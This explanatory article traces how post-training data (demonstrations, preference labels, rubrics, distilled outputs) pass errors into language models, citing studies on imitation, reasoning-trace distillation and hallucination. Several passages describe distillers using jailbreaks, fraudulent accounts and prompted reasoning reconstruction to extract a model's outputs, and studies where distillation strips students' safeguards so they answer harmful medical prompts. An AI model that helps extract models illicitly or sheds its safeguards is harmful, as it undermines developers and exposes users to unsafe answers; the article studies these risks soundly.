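# Hazards of distillation data and human annotation data in language model post-training

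## How post-training data are made

To make a large language model, developers first train a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters) to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in web pages, books and computer code. The resulting pretrained model can continue almost any document, but it makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, since many documents contain lists of them. Post-training is the further training that turns such a model into an assistant. It needs far less text than pretraining, and people or other models produce much of that text specifically for post-training: example answers, ratings of answers, and lists of criteria for grading answers.

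A hypothetical question can be used to trace how these data pass from the people and models that make them into the tuned model. At what temperature does water boil on the summit of Mount Everest? The right answer is about 70 °C, because air pressure there is about a third of that at sea level. Suppose that the wrong answer, 80 °C, enters the data at some point.

### Example answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers pair each prompt with an answer worth imitating and train the model to reproduce that answer token by token. For a prompt x and an answer made of the tokens y₁ to y_T, training lowers a quantity called the cross-entropy loss:

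$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here p_θ is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, gives to the next token of the example after reading the prompt and the answer so far. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Lowering the loss therefore means raising the probability of every token in the example, right or wrong. If the example answer gives 80 °C, the loss falls as the model gives "80" a higher probability, just as it would for "70" if the example gave 70 °C. Training also raises the probability of an opening compliment or a needless bulleted list when the example contains one.

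The training loss normally leaves out the prompt. Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of his course on post-training that developers mask the user's words so that the model learns to write responses rather than prompts. A false claim in a prompt therefore does no direct harm unless the response accepts it.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the classic account of the whole procedure. It describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data firm Scale AI, and chose them by a screening test. The SFT set covered only about 13,000 prompts, and the model went through it 16 times, repeating any errors in the demonstrations each time. Judged by validation loss, the model was overfitting after the first pass, but further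 passes still improved the ratings that people gave its answers.

### Comparisons and reward models

People often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. Preference data are records of these choices. Ouyang and colleagues showed annotators four to nine answers to each prompt, asked them to rank the answers, and split each ranking into pairs. Nine answers make 36 pairs, so one careless ranking can add many bad comparisons to the data.

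The rating form also matters. Lambert's *Lecture 8* contrasts a five-point scale that allows "about the same" with an eight-point scale, used for early versions of Anthropic's Claude, that has no middle option and so forces a choice. Most developers then reduce either kind of rating to a winner and a loser, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. Suppose one answer to the Everest question is "About 70 °C, because the air pressure is so low," and another wrongly gives 80 °C in three tidy paragraphs. An annotator who doesn't know the correct figure and has no time to look it up may well choose the longer answer.

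A reward model turns these choices into a score that a computer can apply to new answers. The usual method rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Each item has a positive strength, and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths added together. With the strengths written as powers of e, this becomes

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

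where r is the score. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the difference counts; adding ten points to every score changes nothing. To fit the model, developers take a language model, replace its output layer with one that gives a single number, and adjust the parameters to lower the loss −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs.

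For the mislabelled Everest pair, lowering the loss means giving a higher score to the answer with 80 °C. A single pair does not show whether the annotator chose that answer for its figure, its length or its assured tone. Over many thousands of pairs, the reward model gives weight to whatever features predict the choice, including length if annotators tend to prefer longer answers. In the InstructGPT work, annotators agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of the groups they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of a group left out of training 69.6% of the time. The models therefore matched annotators' choices about as often as annotators matched each other's. These figures do not measure whether the scores favoured true answers. The instructions to annotators prioritised helpfulness during training, and put truthfulness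 and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

Reinforcement learning then puts the score to use. The model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model, so that the quantity to raise was roughly

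$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

with π for the model in training and β for the strength of the penalty. This stage ran on 31,000 prompts without any human labels. A mistake in the reward model could thus shape answers that no annotator ever saw. The leverage of such small datasets is striking all the same: raters preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

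Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model without a separate reward model, by putting the language model's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula. The score of an answer becomes β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), which measures how much more likely the answer is than it was under a frozen reference copy. Training directly widens the gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers. DPO leaves the labels unchanged, so the pair with the wrong winner still pushes the model towards 80 °C.

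### Three forms of distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs or token probabilities of another, the teacher. The term covers three procedures that pass on faults in different ways.

In the simplest form of distillation, the teacher writes answers and the student is trained on them with ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT). If the teacher writes 80 °C, the student is trained on 80 °C just as if a human had written it. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, notes that people usually mean this method when they accuse one company of distilling another's model. It requires access only to the teacher's text. That text has become harder to get from reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Commercial services stopped returning the reasoning, and developers turned to open models or to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions).

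Distillation on token probabilities passes on more. At each position the teacher, q, supplies a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the student, p_θ, learns to match the whole spread:

$$L = -\sum_{t}\sum_{k} q(k \mid x, y_{<t}) \log p_\theta(k \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The inner sum runs over all possible next tokens k. After "Water boils there at about", a teacher might give "70" a probability of 0.6, "71" 0.2 and "80" 0.1. Sampled text would contain only one of these. Training on the full distribution also transfers the teacher's uncertainty, including the small probability it gives the wrong figure, even when the text itself is correct. The method generally requires teacher and student to share a tokeniser, the scheme that cuts text into tokens, so it suits models from the same developer's family.

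In on-policy distillation the student writes the text, and the teacher's probabilities for that text supply the training signal. The motive is a mismatch that the other two forms leave in place. A student that has practised only on the teacher's sentences has never had to continue from its own mistakes, and in use it must. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, borrows a result from robotics-style imitation learning: the total error of a learner that only copies can grow with the square of the length of the task, while a learner corrected on its own attempts can keep the growth linear. He offers this as an analogy for language models and not as a guarantee. The objective is

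$$L_{\text{OPD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim p_\theta} \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities lie from the teacher's. In practice developers often use a cheaper signal for each token the student writes: the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. Suppose the student writes "70" with a probability of 0.5, and a mistaken teacher gives that token 0.05. The signal is −2.3, and training makes the right answer less likely. No false sentence stands anywhere in a dataset, so a person who reads through the training text will find nothing to correct. According to Lambert, recent models such as Qwen3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro used these newer kinds of distillation.

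### From human answers to generated ones

When Ouyang and colleagues did their work, people were the only dependable source of good answers. That changed once models reached about GPT-4's ability. Lambert judges that such models now write better answers than most human writers can supply at scale, except on some of the hardest problems. Price is at least as strong a reason to use models. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, and one from a language model costs less than a cent.

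A typical pipeline starts with a stock of good prompts, often written by people. A strong model writes variations on them, and the same model or another one answers. A filter removes duplicates, malformed text and answers that fail a check, and the rest is used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For example, a model might turn a prompt about water boiling at sea level into a question about its boiling point at the top of Everest. This step can introduce faults, since a variation may contain a false premise or happen to match a question from a public test. Suppose the teacher, the model that answers, wrongly gives 80 °C. A filter that compares answers with known results will catch the error if somebody has supplied the correct temperature. An LLM judge, a language model that rates the answers, may miss it, particularly if it comes from the same family as the teacher and has the same gap in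 its knowledge.

Much depends on the filter because there is so much data. Stanford's Alpaca dataset, from 2023, had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens. OpenThoughts 3, a reasoning dataset from 2025, has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, which would take one person reading full time roughly 250 years to read.

Generated data have not replaced human data everywhere. Academic work finds generated preference labels about as good as human ones, but the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as an advantage over competitors, and test sets still depend on people for the right answers. Lambert repeats a rule of thumb, more folklore than finding, that human data are noisy but not very biased, while generated preference data are consistent but biased. The point about generated data is the more useful one, because consistency makes a biased dataset look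 clean.

### The people who make the data

Human annotation for post-training has grown from a team of forty contractors into an industry. Crowd platforms still offer simple rating and labelling, but spending has shifted to firms that recruit professionals. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) lists Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing among those hiring bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors. Mercor alone took on more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. In November 2026 it raised money at a valuation of $20 billion, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). The Swedish business site Dagens PS, in *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, reports hourly pay of $12 to $25 for simple tasks and $75 to $200 for licensed professionals. The professionals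 write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems hard enough to make a model fail, and then correct its answers.

They also write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading the answers to one prompt. Code can be tested automatically by running it, and models improved quickly at coding by trial and error against such tests. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies pay professionals to write rubrics for these tasks. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a former journalist, given the pseudonym Katya, who joined a Mercor project where several hundred people did this work. They invented questions that a user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and detailed what made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. Nobody told Katya which company's model she was helping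 to train.

During reinforcement learning, an LLM judge typically checks each answer against the rubric, and the weighted total serves as the reward. For the Everest question, an expert might give five points for a temperature near 70 °C, three for an explanation by air pressure and one for brevity. If the expert writes only "states a specific temperature", 80 °C earns full marks every time the model gives that answer in training. Real rubrics have similar gaps, such as one Lambert reprints for a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. Its five hard rules cover number, variety of cultures and periods, historical significance, mysterious origins and a sense of intrigue. None of them requires the artefacts to exist, and accuracy is mentioned only in a softer principle about clear and well-organised writing. Language models also write many rubrics, often from a reference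 answer, in which case an error in the reference becomes a grading criterion.

Working conditions can also cause errors. A contractor whom the Istanbul news site bianet calls Victoria described a client that sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over, while rubrics changed and team leaders rarely answered questions. This is one person's account, and it includes no measurement of the resulting data, but an annotator in that position has little reason to take the time to check facts. Buyers know that early batches are poor. Lambert describes a typical contract of about $500,000 in which the buyer throws away much of the first deliveries while the instructions are still being worked out. Laboratories seldom publish those instructions, so outsiders can't compare what annotators were told to do with what the model learned.

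Developers also share data suppliers. Mercor's co-founder Foody (2026) writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company serves frontier laboratories and ordinary businesses from the same network of experts. A habit common among those experts could therefore appear in models from developers that never exchanged data.

### Wrong content, wrong origin, wrong pattern

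The 80 °C figure is an error in the record's content. A physicist can spot it by reading the record, whether it came from a contractor, a teacher model or a carelessly written rubric.

A record can also be true but come from the wrong source. An answer may correctly say that water boils at about 70 °C on the summit of Everest, but a chatbot may have written it and a firm may have sold it as an expert's work. Or the question may come from the test later used to evaluate the model. Reading the record more closely won't reveal either problem, so the buyer has to know where it came from or compare it with material from elsewhere.

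A wrong pattern is visible only across many records. Ten thousand answers may each be accurate and genuine, but the longer answer is preferred in nearly every comparison, or none of the answers contains an admission of not knowing. A reviewer who checks records one at a time will approve them all, and the model will still learn the pattern in training. Counting can expose such a pattern once someone thinks of what to count. Detection is harder when the pattern has no visible connection to the behaviour it produces, as in subliminal learning, where a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from data that contain no mention of it.

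## What a student model copies from its teacher

A teacher's layout, tone and stock phrases recur in nearly every answer it writes, while a given fact may appear only once, so the student gets far more practice at the form. This largely explains why it picks up form before competence. Suppose ten thousand training answers all open with an overview followed by a numbered list, but only one gives the boiling point of water on Everest. That one answer doesn't contain everything the teacher learned in pretraining about pressure and altitude. If asked about the summit of K2 instead, the student may well give a wrong figure in a tidy, confident answer.

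### The imitation models of 2023

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested open models trained to imitate ChatGPT. Many people believed at the time that such models had nearly caught up with it. The researchers trained GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on up to 150 million tokens of conversation with ChatGPT. About 50,000 of the conversations came from ShareGPT, a website where users posted their chats. Around 70 crowdworkers then compared the models' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and judged about 70% of the imitation answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

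Benchmarks gave a very different result. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before imitation and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. General knowledge and coding did not improve either, and adding more imitation data left the scores flat or lowered them. But more data did bring the model's style closer to ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA did the same 13% of the time, a model trained on 20 million tokens did so 50% of the time, and one trained on 150 million tokens did so 81% of the time. That is close to the 83% rate at which two separate ChatGPT answers to the same prompt matched.

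The crowdworkers missed the gap because they lacked the expertise and time to check the content. In one example, the imitation model compared two reinforcement learning algorithms in ChatGPT's format, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but got the differences completely wrong. Using GPT-4 as the judge didn't help, since its ratings followed the same trends as the crowdworkers'.

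Imitation did transfer some competence when the data were narrow. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, and training on these raised the same LLaMA's score from 20 to 27. They concluded that fine-tuning mostly draws out what a model learned in pretraining, and that improving the base model helps more than adding imitation data. They also warned that training on answers beyond the student's knowledge could teach it to guess.

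Later distillation results have made much of this pessimism outdated, at least in mathematics and coding. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 long solutions by the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The student's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 16.7% to 56.7% (from 5 to 17 of 30 problems). OpenAI's o1-preview, a leading reasoning model a few months earlier, scored 44.6%.

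Compared with the 2023 experiments, the student was larger and better pretrained, the examples covered a narrow field, and they showed the teacher's working as well as its answers. The first two changes had already helped in those experiments. The earlier study is therefore more accurate as an account of when imitation fails than as a forecast. Its finding about facts also stands, because nobody has shown that 17,000 worked solutions can give a student its teacher's broad knowledge of the world.

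### Correct answers and coherent steps

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while it works towards an answer. Developers usually throw away traces that end in a wrong answer because they assume a student would learn the mistakes. To test how much correctness matters, Li, Cao and colleagues took 4,618 correct traces from another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, and damaged them in several ways. They trained a fresh copy of the student on each damaged version, and another on an equal number of traces with wrong answers, then averaged each copy's accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks.

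| Training traces | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the untrained student) | 56.7 |
| Correct and intact | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Sentences with phrases such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All reasoning steps deleted, solution kept | 49.5 |
| Extra steps inserted throughout | 44.5 |

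Training on wrong answers lowered the student's accuracy by only 3.2 points. Accuracy also held up surprisingly well when much of the arithmetic was nonsense, but not when all of it was. Shuffling the steps eliminated the entire gain from training. The most telling result, which is not in the table, came from deleting two-thirds of the steps. The student picked up the style of a reasoning model, using reflective phrases 45 times as often as before training and writing nine times as much, but its accuracy fell to 53.5%, below that of the untrained model.

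Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, obtained a similar result with newer and mostly smaller students. Their teacher, Qwen3-4B, attempted 3,000 problems 16 times each, producing 22,222 correct answers and 25,778 wrong ones. Students trained only on the attempts with wrong answers were 97.7% as accurate in mathematics as students trained on those with correct answers. On tests of science, coding and general reasoning, the two groups differed by about one point on average.

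The researchers also tested the students on the problems whose wrong solutions they had trained on. A student with 4 billion parameters solved 13.1% of them before training and 34.6% afterwards, so it had not simply memorised the wrong answers. An identical student trained on correct solutions reached 36.4%. Yu and colleagues infer that students mainly learn a way of working, such as breaking a problem into parts and following a derivation to the end, and apply it to knowledge they already have.

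This is reassuring about data with many scattered slips. A trace with a wrong final answer may be sound for most of its length, and the slips vary from problem to problem while the method stays the same. It is less reassuring about an error the teacher makes every time. If all of a teacher's traces about Everest use 80 °C, the wrong figure is as consistent as the method, and neither experiment tested that case.

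### Small students and strong teachers

Copying a teacher's way of reasoning helps a student model only if the student can carry it out. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten students, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, on long, reflective solutions and, separately, on short solutions to the same mathematics problems. All five students with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better after training on the short solutions, while all five with 7 billion or more did better after training on the long ones. A Qwen student with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 27.0% after long solutions and 34.2% after short ones, while a Qwen student with 32 billion averaged 73.0% and 59.3%, respectively.

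The researchers found that the tokens that had moved most in the students' predictions were mainly words of style such as "wait", "But" and "Let". *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes how copying this style can lead small distilled models to repeat themselves or keep reflecting without ever producing an answer. Li, Yue and colleagues got better results by mixing long and short solutions. A student with 3 billion parameters averaged 45.9% when trained on one long solution for every four short ones, compared with 43.4% on short solutions alone and 40.3% on long ones alone.

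*Beyond the Answer* (2026) distinguishes the content of a trace from how readily a particular student can learn from it. A valid derivation may be too hard for the student to use, and the student can learn a wrong step because its wording is familiar. Checking that the teacher was right therefore isn't enough to show whether its traces will help.

The 2025 experiments on small students did not compare the distilled students with the same students before distillation. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) added this comparison in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, using the original code and data, and found that distillation had made the student worse in most configurations. Qwen's instruction-tuned models were already good at this kind of mathematics, so the earlier work had largely been comparing how much distillation harmed them.

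Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers led the students by more than 30 points, and let each teacher contribute every problem it had solved. Distillation now helped on most tasks. When they compared a larger teacher with a smaller one, the smallest students still tended to learn better from the smaller teacher on 8 of the 11 tasks where distillation worked. When they compared long reasoning with short, the weaker teacher had this advantage on only 2 of 10 tasks. Where the teachers differed widely in ability, the stronger one produced students at least as good, mainly because it solved more problems and so supplied more examples. Most of these results come from single training runs with small test sets, so the count for any one kind of comparison could easily change.

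The evidence that distillation can harm student models looks solid. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained students of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on a range of teachers, made by blending the weights of a reasoning model with those of a model that answers briefly. The students scored below their untrained versions at 41 of 54 points tested. Long reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because students whose teachers had no reasoning model blended in also scored below their untrained versions in six of nine cases.

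In the same experiment, Kim and colleagues found a small set of directions in the students' weight changes that went with parts of the copied form, namely reflective words, a monologue format and long solutions. After they removed this set from students of the reasoning models, the rate of reflective words early in an answer dropped from between 10 and 16 per thousand to 1.3 or fewer. None of the edits raised the students' average accuracy above that of the untrained models, so the habit of writing words like "wait" was not the only cause of whatever accuracy they had lost through distillation.

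### When the provider shows only a summary

Commercial services that withhold a model's reasoning often show a short summary instead, partly to stop competitors from training on the full text. In a full trace, each step follows from the text before it, but a student trained on summaries has to learn to go from the question to a conclusion with most of the working left out. The experiment with deleted steps tested something similar. Its training examples kept the teacher's finished solution, with a full explanation, but dropped all the thinking before it, and the student ended up 7 points below its untrained score. A finished solution isn't the same as a provider's summary, so this result is only a rough estimate of the effect of training on summaries.

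*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to let users read a model's reasoning while making it less useful as training data. The method deletes self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait" and puts each intermediate conclusion before the steps that lead to it. People can still follow the reasoning, much as they can follow a proof that comes after its theorem, but a student trained on it has to state conclusions before working them out. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 46.88% on AIME 2024 after training on the rewritten traces, against 54.17% with the originals, so the rewriting made copying less effective but did little to prevent it.

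Their reason for deleting the self-talk also helps to explain why style moves so readily. If the student assigns the probabilities p to the possible next tokens, and the training text contains token y, the gradient of the loss with respect to the student's raw output scores has the squared length

$$\|p - e_y\|^2 = 1 - 2p_y + \sum_i p_i^2$$

where e_y is a list of zeros with a 1 in the place of token y. The length is near zero when the student already expects y, and greater than 1 when it gives y almost no chance. Students find "Hmm" and "Wait" hard to predict, so these words pull strongly on the parameters while adding nothing to the mathematics. Still, removing every sentence with such phrases cost only 3.3 points in the experiments of Li, Cao and colleagues, so the reordering may do more of the damage.

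Summaries also make errors harder to locate. A full trace might show that a teacher wrongly assumed the air pressure on Everest is half that at sea level, then correctly calculated a boiling point of about 80 °C from it. The summary "estimates the boiling point from the air pressure" leaves out the wrong assumption, so a reviewer can see that the answer is wrong but not why.

Distillers can ask a model to reconstruct reasoning it doesn't show. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek had Claude imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Such a reconstruction starts from a known answer, so it probably contains fewer false starts and recoveries than real reasoning. The deletion experiments suggest that student models need both.

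### Accusations of copying

In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude: over 150,000 by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. An advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), also names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI and describes distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and its post argues for export controls and includes no reply from the companies. The advisory lists GPT-5, released in August 2025, among the teachers of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 but dates R1 to early 2025, so the list can only make sense if it covers later updates under the same names. Even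 if every count is right, the amount of data extracted does not by itself show what a student model learned. In 2023, training on 150 million tokens of chat left LLaMA no better at factual questions, while training on 17,000 well-chosen traces later more than tripled a student's score in a mathematics competition. Finding out what the accused companies' models gained would require tests of those models or access to their training data.

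### Models that give another model's name

Language models commonly misidentify themselves, and people often take a model calling itself ChatGPT as proof that it was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found identity confusion in 7 of 27 models, and *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 named the wrong developer. Of those 11, five named OpenAI, four DeepSeek and four Anthropic, with some naming more than one.

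How often a model misidentifies itself depends heavily on the questions. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used prompts designed to get round a model's trained description of itself. DeepSeek-V3 claimed to be another known model in about 25% of attempts and R1 in 29%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly ever did. Among replies to prompts without identity-related keywords, the DeepSeek rates were 7% and 5%.

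A model can learn in pretraining to call itself ChatGPT, without anyone setting out to copy OpenAI, because the web now holds a great many ChatGPT conversations. Lee and colleagues read false identity claims as signs of distillation, but their own figures suggest that the claims come from pretraining. Pretrained Qwen2.5 models gave a false identity in 17% to 21% of attempts, and the post-trained versions almost never did. For the largest Llama 3.1 model they tested, the rate fell from 29% to 8%. Because post-training hides the error, a model that gives its correct name may have trained on just as much of another model's text as one that gives a false name.

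Some models misidentify themselves in ways that are hard to explain as copying. Google's Gemini-Pro claimed in Chinese to be Baidu's Wenxin, and GPT-4 has called itself GPT-3. The Chinese company iFlytek was accused of copying after its Spark model named OpenAI as its maker. It denied this and blamed widely used training data. Li, Zhuang and colleagues attributed the misidentifications in their sample to hallucination, because the models' outputs differed so much from those of the models they named. That difference is good evidence that one model isn't a renamed copy of the other. It's weaker evidence against some training on the other model's answers, which could pass on a name without making the two models alike in general.

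### Refusals, safeguards and political slant

A student model can learn to refuse requests as easily as it learns to write lists, if its training data contains refusals. Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitation models produced less toxic text as the amount of ChatGPT data grew, because the models had learned to decline requests the way ChatGPT does. Anthropic claims nearly the opposite, that illicit copies are "unlikely to retain" the original model's safeguards. It has a commercial interest in that claim and reports no tests to support it.

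Independent experiments partly support the claim. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) describes a Llama-3 student with 8 billion parameters, trained only on the answers of the medical model Meditron-7B. On 50 harmful medical prompts, the student gave unsafe answers to 43, its teacher to 33, and the same Llama model before distillation to 23. Because the teacher itself answered most of the prompts unsafely, the result is stronger evidence that the student lost its own safeguards than that it failed to inherit the teacher's.

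*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) also reports that, across several model families, distillation on harmless tasks made students both more useful and more willing to comply with harmful requests. *DART* (2026), which deals with questions about demographic groups, similarly found that a student learned the teacher's reasoning but not the restraint that kept the teacher's answers safe.

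These findings are consistent with those of 2023 because the students had different starting points and training examples. The original LLaMA had no training in refusal, and the data from ChatGPT supplied some. A modern student usually starts with safeguards, which a dataset of harmless tasks can erode by giving it thousands of examples of answering and none of declining. The campaigns that Anthropic describes mostly sought coding, tool use and reasoning, where refusals would be rare, so its prediction is plausible for a student that gets no safety training afterwards. But the accused companies can add such training, and a developer that distils its own model on the same kind of data runs the same risk.

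Including safety in the distillation data does not guarantee a safe student. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that when students learned from teachers' reasoning about safety, how safe they became depended on the teacher, but larger and more capable teachers did not reliably produce safer students. Distillation can also weaken some safeguards while strengthening others. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models distilled from a reasoning teacher gave toxic replies to 20.3% of benign prompts, against 17.7% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. The rate of stereotyped replies rose from 4.9% to 10.5%, but in one test of attempts to extract private information, the leak rate fell from 96.5% to 49.7%.

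Political slant can enter through the prompts as well as through the teacher. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, and supposes the purpose was to train models to steer away from such topics. It reports no measurement of the effect. If its account is right, the resulting text would have a slant that DeepSeek requested, which testing Claude's own political leanings would not reveal.

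## Training on answers the model cannot know

A correct training answer can still do harm if it states a fact that the student doesn't have. Suppose an expert answers the Everest question with "about 70 °C", a figure the student can't recall or work out from its pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) still raises the probability of that answer. The student can lower the loss by memorising the figure, or by becoming more likely to give some plausible temperature whenever a question asks for one. The second change also affects its answers about other mountains, where it has no better information, and produces hallucinations, which are fluent, specific statements that are false.

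### Schulman's argument

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known version of this argument in a talk in April 2023. According to The Decoder, he described a pretrained model as containing a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it a function that reads answers off the graph. If the graph already contains the fact that Star Wars is science fiction, training on that question and answer teaches the model to report facts it has stored. But if the graph lacks the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, training on the correct answer, *Solo*, teaches the model to answer even when it lacks the fact.

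The people who write example answers can't see what the model being trained knows, so care alone won't ensure that their answers match its knowledge. A teacher model has the same problem. Schulman predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's answers would learn to follow instructions but also to hallucinate more often.

Leo Gao had argued more generally, in the 2021 essay *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, that a model becomes overconfident when it imitates someone who knows more than it does, and underconfident when it imitates someone who knows less. An expert rarely asks for missing information because the expert already has it. A model imitating the expert asks just as rarely, so it fills the gap with a guess and treats the guess as an observation.

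Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, applied Schulman's argument to distillation. He found that the student may learn to invent answers if only the teacher knew the facts, and may learn to decline questions it could have answered if the teacher did not know them. Goldberg wrote that the core argument "provably holds", but by his own account a model may instead memorise each unfamiliar answer without learning a general habit of inventing answers. He offered no experiments to show how far the habit spreads.

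The SFT version of InstructGPT hallucinated less than the original GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising, where an answer should stay within a supplied text. That result has little bearing on questions that a model must answer from memory.

### An idealised count

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 new questions and answers those correctly. It gets the other 40 wrong if it was trained to always answer, but says "I don't know" to them if it was trained to abstain when it lacks knowledge.

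A test that awards one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise gives both models 60. Suppose instead that a right answer earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 3 and an abstention earns nothing. The first model now scores 120 − 120 = 0 and the second scores 120. Under these rules an answer with probability p of being right is worth on average

$$2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$$

so answering pays only when p is above 0.6. Without a penalty for errors, it pays to answer whenever p is above zero. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accordingly concludes that the best policy under right-or-wrong grading is never to abstain.

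Real models are less tidy than this. Some guesses will be right, about 10 of the 40 if each question has four options. A model can also partly know an answer, and it can't perfectly separate the questions it can answer from those it can't. A long answer may mix true and false claims. Training may also cause the model to get some of the 60 known answers wrong.

### New facts can damage old ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured that damage in PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They used short factual questions built from Wikidata, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. To test the pretrained model's knowledge, they prompted it with each question using ten different sets of worked examples, one set at a time. For each set, they took the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones.

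The facts fell into four categories. The model's most likely answer was always right for "HighlyKnown" facts (24% of the questions) and sometimes right for "MaybeKnown" facts (23%). For "WeaklyKnown" facts (17%), only sampled answers were ever right, and for "Unknown" facts (36%), no answer was ever right.

During fine-tuning the model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on new test questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Up to that point the unknown examples were nearly harmless, and removing them made almost no difference. With further training the model learned them too, and accuracy fell. A simple linear formula fitted the results well:

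$$\text{accuracy (\%)} \approx 36.9 + 7.3K - 8.3U$$

K is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model had learned so far, and U is the same share for unknown examples. A model trained only on unknown facts correctly answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown test questions at its best stopping point, but 55.8% after 50 passes through the training set. Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on kinds of questions that were not in the training set, though by less.

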